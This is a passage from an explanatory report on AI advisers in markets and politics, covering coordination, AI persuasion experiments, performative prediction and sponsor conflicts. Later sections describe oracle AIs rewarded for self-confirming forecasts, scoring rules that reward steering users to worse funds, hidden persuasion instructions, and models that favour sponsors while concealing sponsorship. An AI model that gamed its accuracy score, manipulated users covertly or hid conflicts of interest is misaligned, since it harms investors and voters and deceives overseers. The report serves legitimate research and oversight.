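Hardly anyone would hold back after ten confirmations, and Morris and Shin call this way of communicating "artificial and foolish". Anna would do better to send one email and ask for no confirmation. She would then learn nothing from Ben's silence, and could be 99 percent sure that he had received the email. Ben would know that she had written, so both could buy.

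The single email works because it comes close enough to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989) defined this closeness in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. Something is common *p*-belief if everyone involved thinks it at least *p* likely, thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. The single email creates common belief at 99 percent, and Anna and Ben need only two-thirds. The chain of confirmations never creates it even at 50 percent, because whoever is waiting for a reply thinks the last message probably got lost.

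Near-certainty that others received the same private advice is enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy, but it may not be enough for choosing an exact price. Suppose an adviser privately gives Anna and Ben a price of either $20 or $30, and their figures differ 1 percent of the time. They want only to name the same price, and their loss grows with the square of the gap. If Anna sees $30 and expects Ben to repeat his figure, her best choice is $29.90, because he may have seen $20. If Ben expects her to do that, his best choice after seeing $30 is $29.80. Further rounds of reasoning bring both to $25, whatever they saw.

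Private messages also arrive at different times. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, either at once or after a short delay, and the loss from acting alone, even briefly, outweighs the gain from acting together. Anna waits until she is sure that Ben has started, and Ben waits until he is sure that she has, so neither ever starts. A post on X, by contrast, has a timestamp that everyone can read.

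### How many people must get the same answer

Suppose that a buyer again gains $1 if at least 60 percent of traders buy an asset and loses $2 otherwise. A chatbot tells its users to buy. Either 40 or 70 percent of traders use the chatbot, nobody knows which, and the others stay out.

If 40 percent use the chatbot, the purchase fails even if every user follows the advice. If 70 percent use it, the purchase succeeds if at least six in seven users follow the advice. Before buying, a user has to ask how many other people use the chatbot, whether it gave them the same advice, and whether they will act on it.

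Her own use of the chatbot is some evidence that many others use it too. If she initially thought it equally likely that 40 or 70 percent of them did, the probability of the larger figure is now 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 0.64. If she is also 90 percent sure that the other users got the same answer, the chance that enough people received the advice is 0.57, which is below the two-thirds she needs. A newspaper report on the chatbot's popularity could change her mind. The table assumes that even someone who didn't use the chatbot would, after such a report, put the probability of the 70 percent figure at 0.8.

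| What she has to go on | Chance that 70% use it | Chance that others got the same answer | Chance that enough people got the advice | Enough to buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own answer | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.57 | No |
| A press report of its market share | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Yes |
| The report and many matching screenshots | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 | Yes |
| The report, but answers are personalised | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.53 | No |

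Even at 0.79 she should buy only if she expects the other users to buy. The press report helps because they have probably read it too. If a friend at the company had told her the market share in confidence, the information would be useless to her, because she would know that the other users still put the chance at 0.57 and were staying out. If everyone expects everyone else to ignore the chatbot, they will all ignore it, however popular it is. A record of price jumps after its earlier recommendations would give users a reason to expect others to follow it.

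Shared screenshots show users that others got the same answer, and they bring the advice to people who never asked for it. Even with only 40 percent of traders using the chatbot, the purchase can succeed if a third of the rest join in after seeing the screenshots. But people tend to post surprising answers, so screenshots may misrepresent what the chatbot usually recommends.

Publicity can also discredit an adviser. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). People who read about the episode learned what Grok was telling others, but also had a good reason not to believe it.

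### When private messages give a sender more power

Unlike a public speaker, who has to tell everyone the same thing, a private adviser can choose whom to tell. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies an informed sender who wants people to adopt a product and can send each of them a different signal. In the basic version, each person cares only about the product, not what others do. The sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing the signals, and everyone knows the rule.

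Suppose the product is good with probability 0.3, and customers buy if they think it at least 50 percent likely to be good. The seller always recommends a good product. If it is bad, he can recommend it to each customer three times in seven and they will still buy, because a recommended product is then good exactly half the time. If he lied more often, customers would stop following his recommendations.

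The seller needs 60 percent of customers to buy. With a public recommendation he succeeds 60 percent of the time, half of it with good products and half with bad ones. With private messages, he can recommend a bad product to only 60 percent of customers, chosen at random, and he does this for five in every seven bad products. Each customer still hears a false recommendation for three in every seven bad products (0.6 × 5/7), so the advice is still just worth following. But the seller now succeeds 80 percent of the time, because he no longer lies to customers he doesn't need.

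The advantage of private advice disappears if the seller needs every customer to buy. It also depends on people buying because they trust the recommendation. If they would buy only when enough others did, each would need to know what the others had heard, and they couldn't learn that from a private message. A manipulator is therefore better off giving advice privately when his audience trusts him, but public statements help him reach people who doubt him.

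An AI adviser could in principle do both, if it secretly chose whom to tell while users believed that everyone got the same answer. But it would risk exposure whenever users compared screenshots, and those comparisons are also one of the main ways it could build a reputation for giving everyone the same advice.

### A soap opera heard alone or in public

San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people, has a loudspeaker on top of its town hall, but hills keep the sound from reaching some homes. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2019) used this gap in coverage to compare private and public delivery of the same message, a 57-minute soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent.

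In 2013 the town broadcast the programme once over the loudspeaker. The researchers invited randomly chosen households within its reach to listen together in a cafeteria. They gave randomly chosen households outside its reach a CD to play at home and hinted that nobody else had one. They then surveyed 340 people in 200 households over the next few days. The table compares each group with people outside the loudspeaker's reach who received no CD, adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. An SD is a standard deviation, the typical spread of people's answers.

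| | Invited to the meeting | Loudspeaker only | CD at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks neighbours see violence against women as a serious problem | +0.63 SD | +0.43 SD | −0.14 SD |
| Says such violence happens in the town | +0.29 SD | +0.42 SD | −0.10 SD |
| Would step in or call the police | +14 points | +10 points | −4 points |
| Signed a petition for a women's support group | +16 points | +1 point | −3 points |
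| All six survey measures combined | +0.35 SD | +0.19 SD | −0.12 SD |

None of the CD's effects was statistically significant. The meeting had its largest effect on what people thought their neighbours believed, as one would expect if publicity works through common knowledge. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so the invitation may have mattered partly because it told people that others would be listening. People in the meeting group were also less hopeful that the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they had realised how common the violence was.

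With only 59 people in the CD group, the study can't rule out that private listening had an effect as large as the loudspeaker's estimated 0.19. The evidence for the 0.50 SD gap between the meeting and the CD is stronger, though the two groups lived in different parts of town and may have differed in other ways. Some people may also have changed only their survey answers. The CD was also more private than a popular chatbot, since its listeners had reason to think they were alone, while a chatbot's users know it has many other users.

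Arias was testing Michael Chwe's argument, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), that public ceremonies and mass media help people coordinate by letting each person know what the others know. One of Chwe's examples is Apple's launch of the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. A new kind of computer is more useful if many other people buy it, and viewers of the advertisement knew that many others were watching. Chwe found that makers of goods like this paid more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to inform each viewer separately.

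### From prices to votes

A public endorsement can move votes as well as prices. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that the television host Oprah Winfrey's support brought Barack Obama about a million additional votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They compared places with high and low sales of her magazine and the books she recommended, taking other differences into account. Places with many Winfrey fans may still have favoured Obama for other reasons that the economists couldn't measure.

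Winfrey may have convinced people that Obama would be a good president, or shown them that he could win. Showing that he could win can matter in a primary, because a voter may not want to waste her vote on a candidate she likes but few others will support. The estimate can't separate these two effects.

Trials of AI persuasion mostly measure only the first kind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues in all. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

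Personal information about the user added only 0.43 points, so private conversation seems to persuade less through tailoring than through the number of factual claims an AI can make in a few minutes. The claims were also less accurate when the models relied on them most. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78 percent otherwise.

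Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that conversations with AI had larger effects on voters than video advertisements typically have (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

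In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, but it lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

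Persuading people to act is partly separate from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. Measuring only people's beliefs can therefore miss much of an adviser's influence on their actions.

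### Why hidden persuasion did so little

Survey participants talk about politics because researchers pay them to. To test persuasion when the subject has to come up naturally, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. They then instructed the AI to argue subtly against some users' views of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

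The hidden persuader had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. The share reached 60 percent only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. To have much effect, a company would have to persuade people openly, and regulators and users could then see what it was doing.

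Their reassurance applies less well to financial advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which shares to buy has already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening. In another part of the same study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to be positive about it with some participants. That moved opinions by 0.168 SD, about five times as much as when the chatbot waited for openings over eight weeks, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. An investor's question is probably closer to this case than to the eight-week one.

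### Influence on opinion without a price to correct it

In all these trials, each person talked with the AI alone, and the researchers didn't test whether it would be more persuasive if participants knew it was persuading thousands of others. As with share tips, researchers could measure the effect of this reputation by telling only one of two groups how many other people the AI had persuaded. The effect might be small for a private opinion on taxation and larger for a vote in a crowded primary, where it matters whom others support.

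A mistaken opinion is also harder to correct than a mistaken price. A share's fundamental value depends on future payments, so investors eventually get evidence of whether they paid too much. Those who think the price is too high can sell, which helps bring it down. Support for universal basic income has no fundamental value to be measured against. Experiments can test whether it discourages work, but they can't settle how much a society should spend to reduce poverty. And someone who thinks the public has been misled can't profit by betting against its opinion, except indirectly by betting on an election.

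A reversal is therefore harder to interpret for opinions than for share prices. When a share price jumps after a post and then falls back, the post probably contained little information. When an AI's effect on opinion fades from 12.9 points to 1.9, people may have forgotten good arguments, heard better ones on the other side, or gone back to agreeing with their friends. Whether the effect fades or lasts doesn't show whether the AI was right or misled them.

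Elections can also turn a temporary change of opinion into a lasting result. An AI adviser that moved 2 percent of voters from one candidate to the other in the last week of a close race could decide the outcome. The winner would serve a full term even if those voters changed their minds a month later.

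## How an AI adviser's predictions can make themselves come true

An AI adviser could gain a reputation for accuracy from its own followers, even if it knows nothing about the shares whose prices it forecasts. If many people ask it about a share and it forecasts a higher price, some of them buy, the price moves towards the forecast, and the forecast looks more accurate. More people then follow its next forecast.

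### How followers improve a forecaster's record

The following formula is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market:

price = (1 − *s*) × fundamental value + *s* × forecast

Here *s* is the fraction of the gap between the original price and the forecast that followers close by trading. At 0 the forecast has no effect on the price, and at 1 the price reaches the forecast. Suppose a share is worth 100, the adviser forecasts 120, and *s* is 0.4. The price rises to 108, so the forecast is wrong by 12 instead of the 20 it would have been wrong by without followers. If the price later returns to 100, the error is 20 again. The adviser's reputation for accuracy therefore depends on when the forecast is scored, and anyone who checks too early credits the adviser for a price move that its followers caused.

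An accurate rival with no followers, who forecasts 100, can even end up with the worse record:

| Followers' pull (*s*) | Price | Popular adviser's error | Accurate rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 116 | 4 | 16 |

Until the price returns to 100, the popular adviser looks better whenever *s* is above one half. If people check only the direction of the forecast, any positive *s* is enough to make "the price will rise" look right and "the price will stay at 100" look wrong. Once the price is back at 100, the errors are 20 and 0 in every row.

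A pull of 0.4 would be very large for a whole market. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* found that people follow AI advice only partly and selectively. If investors with 40 percent of the money each moved halfway towards the forecast, *s* would be roughly 0.2.

A reputation for market influence raises *s* by drawing in people who doubt the adviser's predictions but expect users who trust it to buy. Trusting users might supply 0.25 of a pull of 0.4, and the doubters the other 0.15.

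Investors seem to mistake price moves they caused themselves for skill. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) studied 1,868 American exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When investors put money into such a fund, it usually buys more of the shares it already holds, which pushes up their prices and so improves the fund's own returns. The paper separated this self-inflated part of each fund's return from the rest, and found that new investment responded almost equally to both parts.

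Van der Beck and colleagues describe one fund whose positions were 20 times as large as the daily trading in the shares it held, so a 1 percent inflow meant buying a fifth of a day's volume. The fund's price quadrupled between March and August 2021 and collapsed soon afterwards. Most funds are far less exposed. The researchers attribute about 2 percent of all daily flows to the loop, and 8 to 12 percent in the tenth of funds whose holdings were hardest to trade. The study did not involve forecasts, but users who judge an AI adviser by recent prices could easily make the same mistake.

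### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. They argued that if the outcome stays within fixed limits, and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump suddenly, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it. In the illustration, that forecast is 100.

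A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. They call a model performatively stable if retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers, since the data they influence give no reason to revise them.

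Suppose the adviser learns by making each forecast equal to the last price. With *s* at 0.4, a first forecast of 120 leads to prices of 108, then 103.2, then 101.3, and the error soon disappears. With *s* at 0.95, the error takes about 14 rounds to halve. With *s* at 1, every forecast comes true exactly, so retraining never corrects the error. With *s* above 1, people overreact and the error grows.

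Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the model or the data. For squared errors on a single number, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, like the pull in the illustration.

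Retraining can make a forecast alternate without ever settling. In one example, any forecast of one half or more leads to an outcome of 0, and any lower forecast leads to 1, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This could happen to a traffic app if drivers avoided a road whenever the app predicted congestion and crowded onto it whenever the app predicted clear traffic. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for language models retrained on their own influence.

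A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe a share price. Suppose a share has a 70 percent chance of rising, plus 2 points for every 10 points by which the published forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because it makes the chance exactly 75 percent. But a forecast of 83 percent, which makes the chance only 77 percent, has a slightly smaller average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). The exaggeration reduces the error because it makes the outcome more certain, and more certain outcomes are easier to forecast.

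Perdomo and colleagues call the forecast with the smallest error "performatively optimal", but it is optimal only for the forecaster's score. A forecast's stability or small error doesn't show whether investors gain from having the share pushed up.

Financial models have changed markets in this way before. The Black–Scholes–Merton model gives a price for options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset at a set price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who found that the model "made itself true" by shaping what traders did. MacKenzie distinguished between a model that people merely use, one that changes their behaviour, and one that makes the world more like the model. The outage studies and the Mezzi data suggest that AI advisers have reached the second stage, but there is no good evidence yet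 that they have reached the third.

### How far a provider can move its users

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring a provider's influence by its performative power, the largest change it could cause in the average user's behaviour by changing its system. Nobody can test every possible change to the system, but the effect of any one change sets a minimum for that power. When Mezzi rewrote its assistant's hidden instructions, funds' share of users' purchases rose by 8 percentage points. If the new instructions caused the whole rise, Mezzi's power over that share was at least 8 points.

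Performative power limits how much a provider can gain by steering people. A provider with none can improve its predictions only by learning more about its users, while one with a lot can also make users easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to the difference between a firm that must accept the market price and one that can set it.

In the model that Hardt and colleagues use, a firm has the most power when it is a monopoly and less when users have good alternatives. If two competing firms offer services that users consider interchangeable, each firm's power can fall to zero. If firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly.

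Suppose five equally popular advisers share the pull of 0.4. If one of them forecasts 120 and the others 100, the price is 101.6. If all five forecast 120, the price is 108, as it would be with a single adviser. The advisers don't have to collude to make the same forecast. Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between the market forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so similar training could have an effect similar to collusion.

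Personalisation also increases performative power, because the provider can push each user as far as that person is willing to go. But, like other private advice, personalised advice gives doubters less reason to follow it.

Experiments on individual users could underestimate an adviser's power over prices. Hardt and colleagues' method for estimating the power of recommendation systems assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect anyone else. In a market it does, because one user's purchase changes the price that everyone sees and may persuade others to buy.

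### Why rewarding accuracy can backfire

Some AI safety researchers have proposed an "oracle AI", which would answer questions and make predictions but take no other actions. Armstrong and O'Rorke warned in 2017 that its predictions could still influence the world. If developers reward an oracle for accuracy, it may come to favour self-confirming predictions, which come true only because it made them. In much of the early work, researchers tried to remove this influence by having the oracle predict a world it couldn't affect, such as one in which nobody would read its answer.

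*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how forecasters are rewarded. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But this guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The researchers give a formula for how the forecast affects the actual chance of a run. Combining that formula with squared-error scoring gives these results:

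| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Only the forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are honest, meaning that they match the chance of a run once depositors have read them. An AI gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain, which almost guarantees one. Depositors would much prefer the honest forecast of 10 percent to the one of 90 percent, but both get the same score.

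Repeated retraining would avoid the false certainty. If each new forecast equals the actual chance of a bank run under the previous forecast, the forecasts settle at 10 percent when the first one is below 60 percent and at 90 percent when it is above. An AI that started above 60 percent would end up with a well-calibrated record of predicting bank runs that it had helped to cause, like the prophet in Merton's parable.

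Better scoring rules help only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But this requires the reward for accuracy to vary enormously between probabilities, which they consider impractical. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this in general. In their simulations with five outcomes, the forecasts that maximised the score were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percent.

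Asking the AI to compare several actions creates another problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes an example that also works for investments. Fund A has a 50 percent chance of meeting an investor's target, and fund B has a 25 percent chance. She will buy whichever fund the adviser rates higher, and the adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that fund's actual outcome. If the adviser is honest, she buys A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20 percent chance and reports B's chance accurately, she buys B, and its expected score is −0.56. The adviser scores better by steering her to the worse fund because B's failure is easier to predict.

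Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and scoring each by how much it beats the others. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the investor to B, because its rival can predict B just as easily. The investor must also believe the more favourable forecast for each fund. If one adviser gives A a falsely low forecast while the other is honest, she still buys A, and the dishonest adviser scores 0.22 less than its rival. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these rules, and that in every equilibrium the investor gets the option she would prefer if she knew the truth.

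### What researchers have seen in AI models

Companies train language models largely on text about past events, which no forecast can change. Hudson identifies several ways a model could still come to favour self-confirming predictions. It might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep choosing the model with the best record, even if some of its forecasts came true only because people acted on them. Or a model trained only on the past might behave differently once it had information that people would act on its answers.

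So far the direct evidence comes from toy environments. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a system that recommends content and found that some learning algorithms improved their results by changing their users. A countermeasure prevented this in their simpler tests. In Hudson's toy experiments, scoring rival predictors against each other reduced manipulation that models had already learned. No one appears to have shown that a deployed chatbot chooses forecasts because they will make themselves come true. Such behaviour would be hard to recognise from outside, because a forecast that causes its own outcome looks like a good forecast.

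Experiments with simulated markets show that rewarding accuracy can pull AI models' forecasts away from an asset's true value. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had groups of six AI models spend 50 rounds forecasting the price of an asset worth 60. Each 1-point rise in the average forecast raised the price by about 0.95, and models earned more the closer their forecasts were to the price. Forecasts more than 7 away from the price earned nothing, so a model that kept forecasting 60 during a bubble would have received no payment once the price passed 67.

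The researchers first tested each of 15 models only with copies of itself. Five models produced bubbles in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds, as human players had in five of six markets. With three others, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, the price stayed at or very near 60. When the researchers put six different models together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six had produced bubbles with copies of themselves.

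Gemini 3 Flash also stopped forecasting the true value when it was placed with five models that followed trends. It began by forecasting 60, then started predicting what the others would predict. It earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 388 for the others, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but it earned less and made the swings smaller. The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment had mostly ignored the crowd, but the asset's value in that experiment didn't depend on what the crowd thought.

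Saxena and colleagues' results don't show that any model tried to make its own forecast come true. Each model supplied only a sixth of the average and did not know the formula for the price. An adviser that supplied most of the average would have much more to gain from its own influence.

The loop could be stronger if AI systems also placed the trades. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reports on AI models that traded with one another in a simulated auction. The models forecast that recent price moves would continue, and they traded on these forecasts much more consistently than human investors usually do. Instructions designed to suppress the models' biases made bubbles smaller, while instructions that encouraged those biases made bubbles larger.

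### When the loop weakens

Traders who know that the share is worth 100 can sell it at 108, which reduces the followers' effect on the price. If they cancel half of that effect, the price is only 104. Van der Beck and colleagues found that about half of the initial price impact of funds' purchases disappeared within 5 to 10 days. If the same happened here, a trader who sold short at 108 could buy back at 104 and earn almost 4 percent before costs. But if new followers first pushed the price to 116, she would be losing more than 7 percent and might have to abandon the trade. Some well-informed traders may prefer to buy while the price is rising, as Gemini 3 Flash did.

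Users can also learn to bet against the adviser. Alzahrani shows that this pays when the crowd gives a message more weight than its accuracy deserves. Suppose the adviser's record justifies moving a quarter of the way from 100 to its forecast of 120. The best estimate of the share's value is then 105, so users should sell at a price of 108. If the record justifies moving 60 percent of the way, the best estimate is 112, and they should buy at 108.

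As more people trade on this difference, the adviser's pull on prices should move towards the level its accuracy justifies. An adviser that knew nothing would eventually lose its followers, though trust can rise and fall in cycles if people learn only from the latest results.

In some markets, a high forecast can lower the price. If an adviser forecasts a high price for wheat, farmers may plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) compared markets of this kind with speculative ones, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the forecasters. Where high forecasts lowered the price, it swung back and forth but soon settled near its true value. The price took longer to get close to that value where high forecasts raised it, as in share markets.

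### The most exposed markets

The prices of thinly traded assets are the easiest to move. In the formula that van der Beck and colleagues use, the price impact of an order is roughly the asset's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading. If a large company's shares have a daily volatility of 2 percent and an adviser's followers place orders worth 1 percent of a day's trading, the share price moves by about 0.2 percent. If a small token has a daily volatility of 20 percent and the followers' orders equal a whole day's trading, the token's price moves by about 20 percent.

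Tokens without a clear fundamental value are also exposed, because there is no obvious date for checking a forecast about them and traders who think the price is too high have little to base their bets on. The pull could then be close to 1, where almost any forecast can come true for a while. Small companies that few analysts follow partly share this problem.

Banks and heavily indebted companies are exposed in a different way, because a forecast can change what they are worth. If lenders demand higher interest after an AI adviser warns of default, the warning may help to cause the default, as a rating agency's downgrade can. There is then no reason for the price to recover, and even someone who scored the forecast years later would credit the adviser with being right.

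Broad index funds and major government bonds are much harder for an adviser's followers to move. Followers also have little effect on some company results an adviser might forecast, such as how many cars a carmaker will sell next quarter. A simple way to check an adviser's reputation is therefore to compare its price forecasts with its sales forecasts. If the price forecasts look excellent but the sales forecasts are no better than anyone else's, much of its accuracy on prices may come from its followers' trades.

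## Who could exploit a trusted AI adviser

An AI adviser's followers can move the price of a thinly traded asset without anyone planning it. Anyone who could choose the adviser's recommendations could move the price deliberately and profit. That might be the adviser's provider, an outsider who influences what it reads, or, in principle, the AI system itself. In experiments, models often favour a sponsor when their operator hints that they should. But nobody appears to have shown that a provider, an outsider or a model has used a chatbot's private advice to move a market.

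### What providers promise

ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Muse are all moving into personal finance (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Since June, Americans on ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have been able to connect their bank and investment accounts to it.

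OpenAI describes the service as "not a replacement for professional financial advice". Its terms also forbid using ChatGPT for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Yet OpenAI wants to help users act on what they learn. Its partnership with Intuit, a financial software company, could let a user go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving ChatGPT. That would create a conflict of interest if Intuit paid OpenAI for each application, but the announcement doesn't mention whether it does.

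Advertising is a more familiar source of conflict of interest. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that ads would be separate and clearly labelled. Only the free plan and the cheapest paid plan were to carry them. People who connect their accounts through the finance feature should therefore see no ads for now, although OpenAI hopes to offer the feature to everyone.

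OpenAI has changed its rules on who may advertise several times, including four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). In January the company had said ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. By 20 November, OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) let approved American advertisers promote brokerages, investing services, mortgages and personal loans, case by case. The policies still keep ads out of conversations about serious financial hardship. They also ban political ads, which partly addresses the concern in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that a model might slant its political answers towards a party that had paid.

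OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* repeats the promise of independent answers and reports that ads had no impact on consumer trust. This finding reveals little about bias, because users would keep trusting a biased adviser as long as they didn't notice the bias.

Google also promises to label ads clearly. In October 2026 it extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and to follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It is now preparing ads inside Gemini chats, according to *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026).

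Anthropic has promised to keep Claude ad-free. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers would reward a company for keeping users engaged, and that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Its new ad categories fit Anthropic's prediction, but they concern which ads may appear, not what ChatGPT recommends.

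A chatbot without ads can still have a conflict of interest through its owners. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so a user who asks Claude about Amazon shares or ChatGPT about Microsoft shares is asking about one of the provider's backers. Chatbots tend to recommend companies like these, but no study appears to have traced the tendency to ownership.

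### What models do for a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Hidden instructions encouraged each model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.

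The models rarely lied, but they often failed to disclose sponsorships. When a user had asked for a different airline and the model mentioned a sponsored one anyway, GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus left it out 98 percent of the time. The models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). They may have inferred that richer users would mind the price less, but richer users are also better sales targets.

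In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, chose the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure dropped to 1 percent. Asking for a table would probably help less with investments, because a table can show which flight costs more but not which share will do better.

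These experiments show how models respond when an operator nudges them, but they don't show whether any provider has given its own chatbot such instructions. They also involve flights and loans, not shares. But the nudge was mild, and a provider that wanted a stronger effect could give firmer instructions or retrain the model.

Human advisers also put their own interests first. In a 2012 audit study, the economists Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. But self-interest doesn't explain all bad advice. In 2021, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero reported that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money in the same expensive way they advised clients to, and kept doing so after leaving the industry. Researchers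 can separate bias from honest error more easily in a model, because they can ask it the same question with and without the sponsor's instruction.

### Resisting a customer and resisting an owner

AI models can be firmer than people when a customer pressures them. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, asked seven AI models to advise an investor on twelve investments, and 1,201 American adults to advise on one each. Six of the investments were fraudulent, including one that promised 40 percent a year with no volatility. Before any pressure, the models endorsed the frauds in 0 percent of cases and people in 13 to 14 percent. When the investor argued back, for example by claiming to have done the research, people dropped their warnings two to four times as often as the models did.

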